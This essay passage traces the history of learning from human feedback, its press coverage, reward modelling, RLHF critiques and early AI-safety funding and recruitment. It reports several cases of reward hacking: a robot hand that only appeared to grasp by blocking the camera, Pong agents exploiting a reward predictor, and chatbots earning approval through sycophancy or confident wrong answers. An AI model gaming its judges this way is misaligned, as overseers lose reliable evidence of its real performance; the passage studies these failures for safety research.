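The researchers started with tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its success. In the Atari games, they blacked out the score on the screen. Most of the judges were contractors, who had a short description of each task and took three to five seconds per answer. The researchers then tried behaviours that had no score, and judged those clips themselves.

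| Task | Judges | Comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | Mostly contractors | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the real reward |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 per game | From better than training on the real score (Enduro) to failing the first level (Qbert) |
| Backflip | The researchers | 900 | Repeated flips, landing upright |
| Moving forward on one leg | The researchers | 800 | Learned in under an hour of judging |
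| Staying level with other cars in Enduro | The researchers | About 1,300 | Almost level for much of the game, but confused by changes of background |

People sometimes taught the agent better than the game's score did. In the racing game Enduro, an agent acting at random hardly ever overtakes a car, so it rarely earns points to learn from, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards passing one. Human feedback failed in Qbert, possibly because short clips of the game can be confusing.

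The main achievement was making human feedback cheap enough to use on complex tasks. Other researchers had trained systems on human judgements before, but on much simpler tasks. Christiano and colleagues had people judge less than 1% of what the agent did. They estimated that training an agent on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 judgements would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

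The researchers also found that feedback has to continue throughout training. When people gave all their feedback at the start, the agent exploited gaps in what the reward predictor had learned. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies.

The most troubling failure appears in OpenAI's post announcing the work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), by Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray, rather than in the paper. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges see depth.

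The robot learned to do what earned approval, without any intent to deceive, and the judges kept approving the wrong behavior because they all saw the scene from the same angle. The formula does not account for systematic errors like this. The researchers were able to fix the problem with the white lines because they knew what a real grasp was and could tell that the robot had not achieved one.

### What the two laboratories claimed

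Christiano and colleagues treated the safety problem as tractable but did not claim to have solved it. They cited Bostrom's book and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for the worry that a system's objective might not match people's values, and wrote that successfully communicating people's real objectives "would be a significant step towards addressing these concerns". They presented the experiments as a step towards practical uses, and hoped that powerful systems could one day serve "complex human values".

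OpenAI opened its post by calling the removal of hand-written goals "one step towards building safe AI systems" and said the algorithm could "infer what humans want". In a section on challenges, it discussed the robot hand and warned that the algorithm is only as good as the judge's intuition about what looks correct. OpenAI also included the reward function its researchers had written by hand for a backflip, which took them two hours and produced a less elegant flip than human feedback did.

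In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) of DeepMind stressed that people "with no technical experience" could teach the system. They wrote that half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough, and gave the backflip as an example of what such feedback could teach. The researchers had judged the backflip themselves, so this small error makes the method look easier to use than the experiment showed. Elsewhere they were harsher than the paper, saying the system "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout, although the agent had made progress in Breakout when a computer supplied the answers. They also presented the endless game of Pong as an example of reward hacking, and warned that the method would not be practical in the real world until it required people to judge fewer clips.

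### Which caveats survived

The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* kept most of the caveats. It reported that harder tasks such as cooking would need more feedback and might be expensive, that the results depended on the judge, and that Amodei considered them limited to very simple environments so far. The article compared the backflipping robot to "a bendy lamp post" and did not mention the robot hand.

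Other reporters again wrote about a robot uprising. Engadget (2017) opened with robots that might "exterminate or subjugate the entire human race". It said that the feedback took too much time for the method to be widely applicable, but ended with the hope that such work could prevent machines "from eventually becoming smart enough to destroy us all". Human feedback is meant to let machines learn tasks that they could not learn otherwise, and it doesn't limit how smart they become.

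In *Google and Elon Musk's Open A.I. Tag-Team Against an A.I. Rebellion*, Patel wrote for Inverse that the solution "might simply be for humans to engage more directly with A.I." He also misreported the two hours that OpenAI's researchers spent writing a reward function as two hours of conventional training, making the new method appear faster.

Both Engadget and Patel explained that AI systems cheat. Engadget compared this to tidying a room by shoving everything into a closet, and Patel mentioned a boat in a racing game that scored points by driving in circles. Both presented human feedback as the answer. Neither article mentioned that agents trained with human feedback had also cheated, in Pong and with the robot hand.

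Axios summarised a Wired story in which Amodei advised people worried about bad outcomes to study "the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today". He called this "less scary and a lot saner" than talking about a problem that might arrive in 50 years. He was recommending a research method, and he had told Baum that he took Bostrom's scenarios seriously. Without that context, the remark sounds as if he thought the danger itself was mundane. Axios introduced the remark by saying the two laboratories were working to make sure AI "never works against humanity's interest", which was much more than Amodei had promised.

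The New York Times covered the work in August. Metz (2017), in *Teaching A.I. Systems to Behave Themselves*, used OpenAI's boat-racing game, Coast Runners, as an example and explained that Amodei and Christiano were building algorithms that accept human guidance. He wrote that this "can ensure systems don't stray from the task at hand", but the robot hand had strayed under this same kind of guidance. His report that the algorithms "are considered a notable step forward in A.I. safety research" is easier to defend.

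### Human feedback against an existential threat

In October 2017, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote about AI risk for The Wall Street Journal. *Protecting Against AI's Existential Threat* (Sutskever and Amodei, 2017) began with a system that OpenAI had built to play the battle game Dota 2. On 8 July it beat a semi-professional player. A month later it beat a professional ranked in the top 50, and three days after that it beat the best solo player in the world. Sutskever and Amodei wrote that the system had learned to trick its opponents and to decide when to fight and when to flee.

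The story was accurate about the pace of progress. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* records that the system "barely" got its first win against the semi-professional in July and beat the top player 6–0 on 10 August.

According to the summary under the headline, the way to avoid "the nightmare scenario of artificial intelligence" was "teaching machines to keep our interests in mind". According to a caption, the idea was to "humanize" AI, so that it does not threaten humanity, by "teaching it to work with humans". The caption's example was the method from the backflip experiment.

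The two researchers probably didn't choose the word "trick", since newspaper editors usually write headlines and standfirsts, and this standfirst refers to the two men in the third person. In June 2016, TIME had similarly paired an apocalypse with a remedy, but there a reporter was exaggerating other people's work. Here the headline and standfirst appeared above the researchers' own article, and one of them had helped invent the remedy.

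The headline refers to a danger to human existence, and according to the standfirst there is a trick for avoiding it. That is reassurance as well as a claim that the problem is tractable. The headline, standfirst and caption omit all the published caveats.

The Dota system was also an odd example to use in promoting human feedback. A match has a clear winner, so the designers didn't need people to judge which play was better. Human feedback is for tasks without a score, and the experiments with it had covered only Atari games and simple simulated robots. A system that learns to trick its opponents could also learn to trick the people giving it feedback, as the robot hand had already done without any skill at deception.

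### Reward modelling and its assumptions

A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), a group mostly from DeepMind, set out what it would take to extend the method to difficult tasks. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* called the general approach reward modelling, in which a reward model learns what the user wants and an agent learns how to achieve it. The group hoped that this could be a "one-stop solution" for a whole class of problems, including side effects and agents that resist being switched off.

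They supported this hope with a short proof. They defined H as the set of all possible complete records of an agent's behaviour in which it avoids these problems. If H contains any records, a reward function that gives reward only for records in H would make the best possible agent behave well. The proof shows that a suitable reward function exists, but gives no way to find it. Leike and colleagues acknowledged this, and listed as open questions whether a neural network could represent such a function, learn it from a practical amount of data and apply it correctly to new situations.

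Their approach rests on two assumptions. The first is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. They found this plausible because most people can do it, and because neural networks had learned other fuzzy concepts, such as the difference between cats and dogs. The second is that judging a result is often easier than producing it. They compared this to a computer science puzzle that asks for a round trip through a network visiting every point exactly once. Finding such a route can take an enormous amount of time, but checking a proposed one is quick. They admitted that this assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, since you can't tell whether "yes" is right without working out the answer, so they proposed asking for an explanation as well.

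Researchers proposed using AI to help people judge work that is too long or technical for them to judge alone. If an agent wrote a fantasy novel, for example, the user could rely on other agents to summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the characters instead of reading all of it. People would have trained those agents in the same way, on easier tasks. MIRI had discussed a related idea in its 2016 talk, crediting Christiano, in which a system could write a story along with a report that helps a person evaluate it.

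Leike and colleagues left open whether errors would build up as each generation of agents helped to train the next. If each generation preserved 95% of what the user wanted, to use a made-up figure, and nothing corrected the losses, ten generations would preserve 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60%. Leike and colleagues hoped that training could reduce these errors, for example by having agents look for one another's mistakes.

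Researchers also openly acknowledged reward hacking. In an Atari experiment, they froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. During training, the predicted score rose while the real score collapsed. Leike and colleagues called the uncertainty over whether people could overcome this in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". They also set aside the question of whose preferences an agent should serve.

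"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) states near the start that success is not guaranteed and that the document is not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. Very few statements from these years distinguish so clearly between calling the problem tractable and assuring readers that it will be solved. A newspaper standfirst could hardly have explained that distinction, but it could have included the word "may".

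### From video clips to chatbots

A language model trained on a large part of the internet can continue almost any text, including insults and false medical advice. In 2022 OpenAI used human feedback to train InstructGPT, a language model designed to follow instructions, and then ChatGPT. The method is close to the one from 2017. People compare two replies instead of two clips, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers use its predictions to train the chatbot. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, which makes the chatbot less likely to produce strange text that the reward model overrates.

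Casper, Davies and colleagues wrote in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that this method had become the main way to prepare the leading language models for release, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. By ordinary engineering standards, this is a great success. As Amodei had hoped, a method tested on a hopping robot also worked on very different systems. It made those systems much more useful, so critics later disputed whether it had done more to speed up AI than to make it safe.

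In 2018, Leike and colleagues had set aside the question of whose preferences an AI should learn. OpenAI then answered it in practice by hiring evaluators and training its models on their preferences. It reported that about half of its evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34, and it had selected people who tended to agree with its researchers. Studies found that ChatGPT models became more politically biased after this training, though nobody knew exactly why.

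Casper and more than thirty colleagues, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan, who had worked on assistance games, classed the method's problems as tractable or fundamental. A problem was tractable if better practice could address it within the method, and fundamental if fully solving it would require a different method.

They considered careless and unrepresentative evaluators a tractable problem. Evaluators are often paid per example, which encourages them to hurry, and some had begun to give their tasks to chatbots. They also considered the robot hand's trick a tractable problem, since it worked only because the judges could not see the whole scene.

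One fundamental problem they listed was that people can't reliably judge difficult work. In one study, evaluators had unlimited time to find faults in summaries written by a language model, yet missed over half of the critical errors. In another, people overlooked security flaws that an AI assistant had put into their code. Another problem they listed was that people can be fooled. The reward model learns what people approve of, so a chatbot can earn reward by sounding confident when it is wrong. Sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear, can get worse after training, though it also occurs in models trained without human feedback.

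The two groups are more alike than their labels suggest. The robot hand and the confident chatbot both exploit a gap between what is good and what looks good to a judge. With the hand, unlike the chatbot, the researchers could see the gap and knew where to draw the white lines. Casper and colleagues concluded that developers should combine human feedback with other safety measures, so that one failure doesn't bring down the whole system.

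### Work that people cannot judge

In July 2023, Sutskever and Jan Leike wrote on OpenAI's blog that they had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Human feedback depends on supervision, they wrote, and "humans won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". Sutskever had co-written the Wall Street Journal article, and Leike had worked on both the 2017 experiments and reward modelling. Fortune (2023) reported that Christiano was also cautioning AI companies against moving too fast.

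This message differed from the 2017 standfirst, but it didn't contradict the research. OpenAI had already said in its first post that the algorithm could be no better than the judge's intuition, and Leike had proposed AI assistants in 2018 because people would eventually need help judging. Researchers knew about this limitation long before the public heard much about it.

Researchers were still studying the method in 2026. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) concerns "on-policy" learning, in which people or programs compare outputs from the current version of the model. It cites both the 2017 experiments and Casper's critique. The topic goes back to the Pong result, where an agent went wrong because the feedback covered only its early behaviour.

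By January 2026, Amodei was the head of Anthropic, and his warnings no longer sounded mundane. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported his warning that AI companies were a source of danger because they could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". It also reported his concern that companies would be tempted to hide worrying signs, such as Claude's strange behaviour in tests. Anthropic had trained Claude with human feedback. If a chatbot can change what its users think, their approval becomes weaker evidence that it is serving them well.

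In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described a "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could prove unsolved theorems, write "extremely good novels" and build difficult software from scratch. People can check some of this work, for example by running a proof through a computer. Novels and large pieces of software are closer to the cases where Leike and colleagues thought human judges would need assistants.

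Neither the 2017 experiments nor the success of chatbots shows that human feedback works when the judges can't tell good results from bad ones. The Atari experiments were convincing because each game kept a score, hidden from the agent, that researchers could use to check whether the judges' approval had produced good play. There is usually no such score for work that nobody can judge.

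## How the engineering framing affected funding

In 2014 two small institutes, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, did almost all the work on AI safety and spent $1.75 million between them. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes and spending had nearly quadrupled, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), a set of estimates by Seb Farquhar. Researchers were learning to present alignment as an engineering problem in the same years, and this presentation may have brought in the money. Open Philanthropy published long explanations of its grants, which allow a partial check of this.

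### The grants and the totals

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | Future of Life Institute | $10 million |
| Mid-2015 | Open Philanthropy | Future of Life Institute | $1,186,000 |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Russell's centre at Berkeley | $5,555,550 over five years |
| September 2016 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $500,000 for one year |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million over three years |
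| October 2017 | Open Philanthropy | MIRI | $3,750,000 over three years |

Musk explained his donation in the announcement, which Siegel (2015) reproduced in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". He said he agreed with them and was therefore funding research. CSER (2015), the Cambridge centre for existential risk that Musk already advised, reported that most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy. The Christian Science Monitor presented the donation differently in its headline, *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015).

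The Future of Life Institute used the gift to hold what Open Philanthropy called the first grant competition aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied, and 37 projects won funding. Three were about machines that learn people's preferences by observing them. Others were about the economic effects of AI or machines that explain their decisions. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of autonomous weapons and $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge.

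Musk's money covered only $6 million of grants in this round, so Open Philanthropy added enough to fund every proposal the judges considered among the strongest. It wanted a broad range of projects because it thought nobody could yet be confident which research would matter. The competition had trouble attracting some of the engineers it was meant for. Deep learning was under-represented among the winners, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small grants were part of the reason, since the organisers had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed.

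Farquhar estimated that the whole field spent $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. The figures are rough. He assumed that a safety researcher at a company cost $300,000 a year, so the total rose whenever somebody left a charity for Google DeepMind, even if they did the same work there. He also counted only organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence, which excluded engineers who were making robots safer for other reasons. MIRI was still the largest research group at the end of 2016, with seven research fellows, and accounted for more than a quarter of the field's spending. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had just arrived.

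These sums are small compared with more recent funding. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion for 2026. These figures include security and training programmes, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones. The amounts expected from 13 funders in 2026, as listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), add up to about $1.85 billion, with some double counting.

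The recent growth in funding is weak evidence about the effect of the 2014 to 2020 framing. Coefficient Giving attributes the growth to rapid progress in AI, which may transform the world within a few years, and to its wish to prepare the field for a wave of new donors.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

Open Philanthropy compared causes by three criteria: how much is at stake, how little other people are doing about it, and how far more work could help. In May 2016, Karnofsky applied them to AI in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and found "extremely high importance, high neglectedness, and reasonable tractability", wording that suggests he considered tractability the weakest part of the case.

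He considered the problem important because of what he called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He thought it had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He didn't think a catastrophic accident was very likely, because he expected people to take precautions, but he was willing to fund work on unlikely events with enormous consequences.

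An example shows how this reasoning works. Take his 10% and add two made-up figures: a 5% chance that transformative AI, once built, kills all eight billion people, and a research programme that would remove one hundredth of that danger. The programme's chance of preventing the disaster within the 20 years is

0.1 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000. Multiplied by eight billion, that is equivalent to saving 400,000 lives. A programme a hundred times less effective would still be worth 4,000 lives, but one that accomplished nothing would be worth none. High stakes can make up for low tractability, as long as there is some.

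In 2012 Karnofsky had rejected an argument he often heard from MIRI's supporters, that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. He therefore needed some reason to think there was useful work to do, and tractability had long been his "biggest reservation". Transformative AI might be more than a century away, and it might be built with methods that had nothing in common with those of 2016.

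He changed his mind because he had come to think that transformative AI might arrive fairly soon, which would make present-day methods more likely to be relevant, and because he had talked to researchers about open technical problems. His list of problems began with building machines that learn values through techniques like inverse reinforcement learning, as Russell had proposed. It also included building systems that don't seize control of their own reward signal and systems that notice when conditions have changed, two problems that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would soon illustrate with a cleaning robot.

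Even then he wrote that there were "real questions" about how much work was worth doing. He decided that a reasonable amount of potential was enough, given how the cause scored on the other two criteria. So the engineering problems affected his decision by getting AI over that threshold, but he never suggested that they were close to being solved.

He also said that working on the problems could build a community of researchers who would be ready when more powerful systems arrived, "which would be difficult to do in the absence of concrete technical challenges". Work on a problem could help in this way even if nobody solved it.

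The calmer framing also suited Karnofsky's views on publicity. He thought frightening coverage had already raised the risk of premature regulation, which would probably do more harm than good at that stage. He also worried that it might turn AI researchers against the whole subject. He therefore had good reason to prefer the research proposed in the open letter to the regulation Musk had suggested at MIT.

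### Whether the framing came first

Musk warned about AI in 2014, before researchers had published their engineering agenda. That October he favoured regulation, but three months later, after attending the Puerto Rico conference, he funded mostly technical research. The conference and the letter may have changed his view of what could be done about a danger he already believed in. They also showed him that respected people shared his concern, and he gave this as his reason for the funding.

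Open Philanthropy was persuaded more slowly, as Karnofsky described in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About* (2016) and at greater length in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He first heard of the alignment problem in 2007 from people who would later belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He found the idea interesting but wondered why so few experts seemed worried. For years he assumed they had a good answer. His best guess at that answer was that people would build advanced AI as a tool that offers information, like a map, and would not need an agent that pursues goals.

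In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He learned that their colleagues mostly weren't interested in the question or feared looking unserious, and didn't necessarily have an answer to it. By June 2014 he was writing that he hoped to make the risk a priority if people turned out to be neglecting it without good reason.

Karnofsky called the publication and reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* his "most dramatic update". He had expected AI researchers to ignore the book or attack it. Instead, it attracted praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. The objections Karnofsky read didn't convince him, and the Puerto Rico conference then persuaded him that the experts had no strong hidden counterargument. He did not treat the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom because he found its wording too broad.

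This order of events gives little support to the idea that the engineering framing influenced funding. Karnofsky was moved most by the reception of a book about how superintelligence could destroy humanity, and he took from Russell the view that the problem was real. He considered tractability later, when deciding how much of his staff's time to spend on the problem.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, came out about a month after Karnofsky's May essay. It cannot have caused a decision he had already announced, but he quickly added a link to it and told readers that it showed what research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. Open Philanthropy may also have influenced the paper. Karnofsky wrote in the essay that his organisation was working with technical advisers to identify the most important concrete challenges. He didn't say that Open Philanthropy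 had asked for a paper, but the four advisers who co-wrote "Concrete Problems" would have known that a large funder wanted a list of such challenges.

The backflip experiment came later still, after every grant in the table except the last.

### Reasons for funding Berkeley and OpenAI

Open Philanthropy justified the Berkeley grant by arguing that a centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it, and would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. It had been studying how philanthropists build new academic fields, and funding a centre seemed to be a very common method. It listed learning values from text and video among the topics the centre might study, but didn't argue that these topics were especially promising.

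The other reason was Russell himself. Open Philanthropy knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was as focused on the risks it cared about, and it considered him a good communicator with a good reputation. He already had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. He would probably not have announced a centre without a much larger sum.

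The staff also forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of their advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The funder would presumably have forecast a research result if it had mainly been paying for progress towards provably beneficial machines.

The OpenAI grant had even less to do with a particular technical method. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a partnership in which Karnofsky would join the board, help oversee safety work and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that OpenAI worked mostly on making AI more capable. It expected companies at the front of the field to matter enormously if transformative AI came early, and it thought that influencing one was much more likely to have the impact it wanted than "supporting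 any particular line of research".

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. By that count, most of the money went to a bet on one organisation's future importance. Open Philanthropy also hoped that the partnership would give safety research more legitimacy and better career options, which is close to the aims of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". But that hope concerned how colleagues would regard the subject, and it could have come true without anyone finding a solution.

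### MIRI's mathematics

MIRI is the best comparison because it shared the concern about superintelligence but considered the problem mathematical, fundamental and far from solved. Its main research programme sought a complete theory of how an ideal machine should reason. One topic was logical uncertainty, or how to assign sensible odds to statements that would take too long to prove, such as a claim about a digit of π that nobody has calculated. MIRI believed that people who built advanced AI without such a theory would make mistakes they didn't understand, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic.

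Before the 2016 grant, Open Philanthropy had its four technical advisers and eight outside academics review some of MIRI's recent work. Daniel Dewey, who had helped draft the 2015 research priorities and now worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research programme. Most reviewers found the work difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the work as a whole to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years and used deep learning.

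Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years. The grant was still the largest MIRI had ever received (MIRI, 2016). Open Philanthropy was partly rewarding MIRI for having described the alignment problem at length since 2001, when almost nobody else did. It also thought its own judgement might be wrong and that the field needed some people who were pessimistic about standard methods.

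The way MIRI presented the problem also counted against it with Open Philanthropy, which believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment or afraid of being associated with it. This is the most direct evidence that a funder cared about framing, though it concerns tone and reputation more than any claim that the problem was solvable.

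The four advisers, Amodei, Olah, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had all co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so Open Philanthropy was asking people who favoured one approach to judge another. They may still have been right, since the outside academics were also unimpressed and Christiano was the most favourable of the four towards MIRI. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed whether or not it had made progress, so the disappointing reviews didn't settle the argument.

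Dewey later quantified his doubts in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work*. He estimated that the mathematical work had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if researchers did little else, and about a 10% chance once he accounted for other approaches. He thought it was much more promising to have machines learn to reason from human examples and feedback. He tentatively gave something like this a 75% chance of working, though he called his arguments for it "pretty loose".

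Here technical promise clearly did affect a funder's opinion, and the funder favoured an approach that engineers could try on existing systems. Dewey also gave weight to what other AI researchers thought. Some of them, including Russell's group, had taken up MIRI's ideas about correctable machines and about specifying values, but few wanted to work on its mathematics. He took this as a sign that the problem was mainly the research, because if it had been MIRI's manner, researchers would have avoided all its topics.

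The engineering framing alone did not determine funding. MIRI had been receiving less than its more conventional rivals, but in October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years. That was $1.25 million a year, slightly more than the $1.11 million a year that Berkeley was receiving from its 2016 grant. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute general support* (2017) attributes the increase chiefly to one very positive review of MIRI's work on logical uncertainty, written by a machine-learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding. Most of the advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had by then funded several other groups. Support increased even though the mathematics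 had not become more like engineering.

Mathematicians no longer seem to need much endorsement to get funding for AI safety work. In 2026, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the funding 12 days after their first conversation.

### Persuasion, friendship and reputation

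The argument from existential risk explains why these funders cared about AI. Musk accepted it before the open letter, and Karnofsky is unlikely to have accepted merely "reasonable" tractability without it. It was also enough to raise some money without help from engineers. MIRI had an income of $1.6 million in 2015, before Open Philanthropy gave it anything, and received $300,000 from a single donor, Blake Borgeson, the following year. But a few million dollars a year from sympathetic individuals would not have paid for university centres. The argument also doesn't explain why Berkeley got eleven times as much as MIRI in 2016, since both were trying to prevent the same catastrophe.

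Personal ties between Open Philanthropy and the researchers were unusually close. Open Philanthropy recorded that Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt met with MIRI together in 2013. In 2015 Amodei helped review applications to the Future of Life Institute's competition, in which a project led by Christiano won a grant. When Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI, where Amodei and Christiano worked, it disclosed that both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The researchers were also producing the engineering framing, so it is hard to separate the framing's influence on Open Philanthropy from their own.

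Karnofsky recognised the danger of an "echo chamber". By the time he published his essay, he and his colleagues had asked 35 AI researchers outside their circle to talk, favouring likely critics, and had spoken with 25 of them. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

Reputation fits Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants better than friendship alone does. MIRI belonged to the effective altruism movement, and Open Philanthropy considered it particularly close to its own values, yet gave it far less than it gave a Berkeley professor. Reputation also fits the second MIRI grant and Musk's statement about leading researchers. It doesn't explain why OpenAI, which was barely a year old, received about nine times as much per year as Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's own explanation for that grant, that it wanted influence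 over a company that might build transformative AI, is more plausible.

The engineering framing probably contributed to some of these reputations. A computer scientist could sign a letter about making AI robust, or join a centre that studied how machines learn preferences, without endorsing Bostrom's whole argument. Each respected person who did so made the subject look safer to fund. If so, concrete problems brought in money indirectly, by making it respectable to work on them. This explanation is consistent with what Karnofsky wrote about building a community, but the grants would look much the same if Russell's standing alone had been enough to attract them.

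The published reasons for grants are limited evidence. Staff at Berkeley, MIRI and OpenAI reviewed the explanations of their own grants before publication, and nearly all the detail comes from one funder that was trying to be candid about judgement calls. A better test would compare applicants with similar reputations who described the problem differently. The 2015 competition had enough applicants to attempt this, but Open Philanthropy could not share the proposals the judges rejected.

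## How the engineering framing affected recruitment

Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre at Berkeley partly to make it easier for researchers to consider a career in AI safety. In July 2017 Amodei told jefftk that there were many more promising research directions than researchers, so the choice of direction depended heavily on what researchers found interesting. If the engineering framing made safety interesting to people who built AI systems, it may have mattered more for recruitment than for funding.

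### Where newcomers could apply

In early 2017 a newcomer had only a few places to apply. MIRI announced in its newsletter that it and the Berkeley centre were looking for summer research interns. It also mentioned workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality, which had collected stories of how these had helped people become MIRI researchers. The Center for Applied Rationality was describing its own success, but the stories show that some of MIRI's staff came to MIRI through a social network rather than a computer science department.

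Machine-learning researchers could learn about AI safety at their own conferences. The first workshop on the subject at a leading conference was in 2016. OpenAI and DeepMind had small safety teams that took interns, and some of OpenAI's came from Berkeley. People from other fields could spend a year studying machine learning at Google Brain. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with ties to effective altruism, published guides to these routes and coached people who wanted jobs at places like OpenAI.

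### What Amodei told recruits

Robert Wiblin interviewed Amodei for the 80,000 Hours podcast that July. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), Amodei described the risks much as he had to Seth Baum a year earlier, from a cleaning robot's mistakes to the destruction of humanity. But he thought there might be a better than even chance that the way to make AI safe would become clear as the technology advanced. He compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the smoke turns out to come from a barbecue.

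Dario Amodei asked recruits for an extremely strong background in machine learning and a deep interest in safety. He said that plenty of people had the interest but machine-learning talent was scarce. OpenAI did not lower its standards for people who wanted to work on safety. He recommended a PhD in machine learning, though it was not the only route. Some people left a PhD after a year or two for an internship and then a job, and his co-author Chris Olah had never gone to college.

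Amodei suggested that listeners test their fit for the job at home by building a model from a recent paper and trying to get it working quickly. He said this kind of work made up more than half the job, so anyone who found it painful would dislike the job. A 17-year-old could do the test with a graphics processor costing about $1,000, he said, and he had considered buying them for teenagers who couldn't afford one.

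Candidates could pass this test without having read Bostrom. Amodei also presented safety as a low-risk career, because the skills were the same as in the rest of machine learning and companies were desperate for them. One colleague had just left OpenAI to run AI at Tesla. Amodei said that if the research turned out to have no bearing on the safety of advanced AI, it would still be useful machine learning, and he would be "pretty happy in that world". MIRI could not offer its recruits quite the same assurance. Amodei thought they could have good careers as software engineers but tended to care more about MIRI's mission than about their prospects.

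Amodei gave listeners a reading list and a programming exercise. Wiblin made a different appeal at the end, calling these jobs among the most valuable anyone could take and hoping that more people would enter a neglected field. This was effective altruism's usual argument, and many of his listeners presumably accepted it already.

The interview also gives some direct evidence of how well the engineering framing persuaded people. OpenAI had about 55 employees, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks. Most of their colleagues thought the issues were worth considering, but many doubted that anyone could do useful work on them yet. Amodei said he had been trying to change this with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the experiments on human feedback. He said some colleagues now saw how to do such work, while others replied that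 it was just machine learning and that they couldn't see its connection to more general AI. Amodei had reason to describe the reception of his own papers favorably, so his report of a mixed result is fairly credible.

### What researchers thought of Russell's argument

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a much larger group. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. To avoid attracting only people with strong views, they left the subject out of the invitation.

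Some respondents read an excerpt in which Russell warned that a capable system would often set variables left out of its goal to extreme values, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then judged whether the problem was important, how valuable it was to work on at the time, and how hard it was. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated these questions with 738 researchers, 17% of those contacted.

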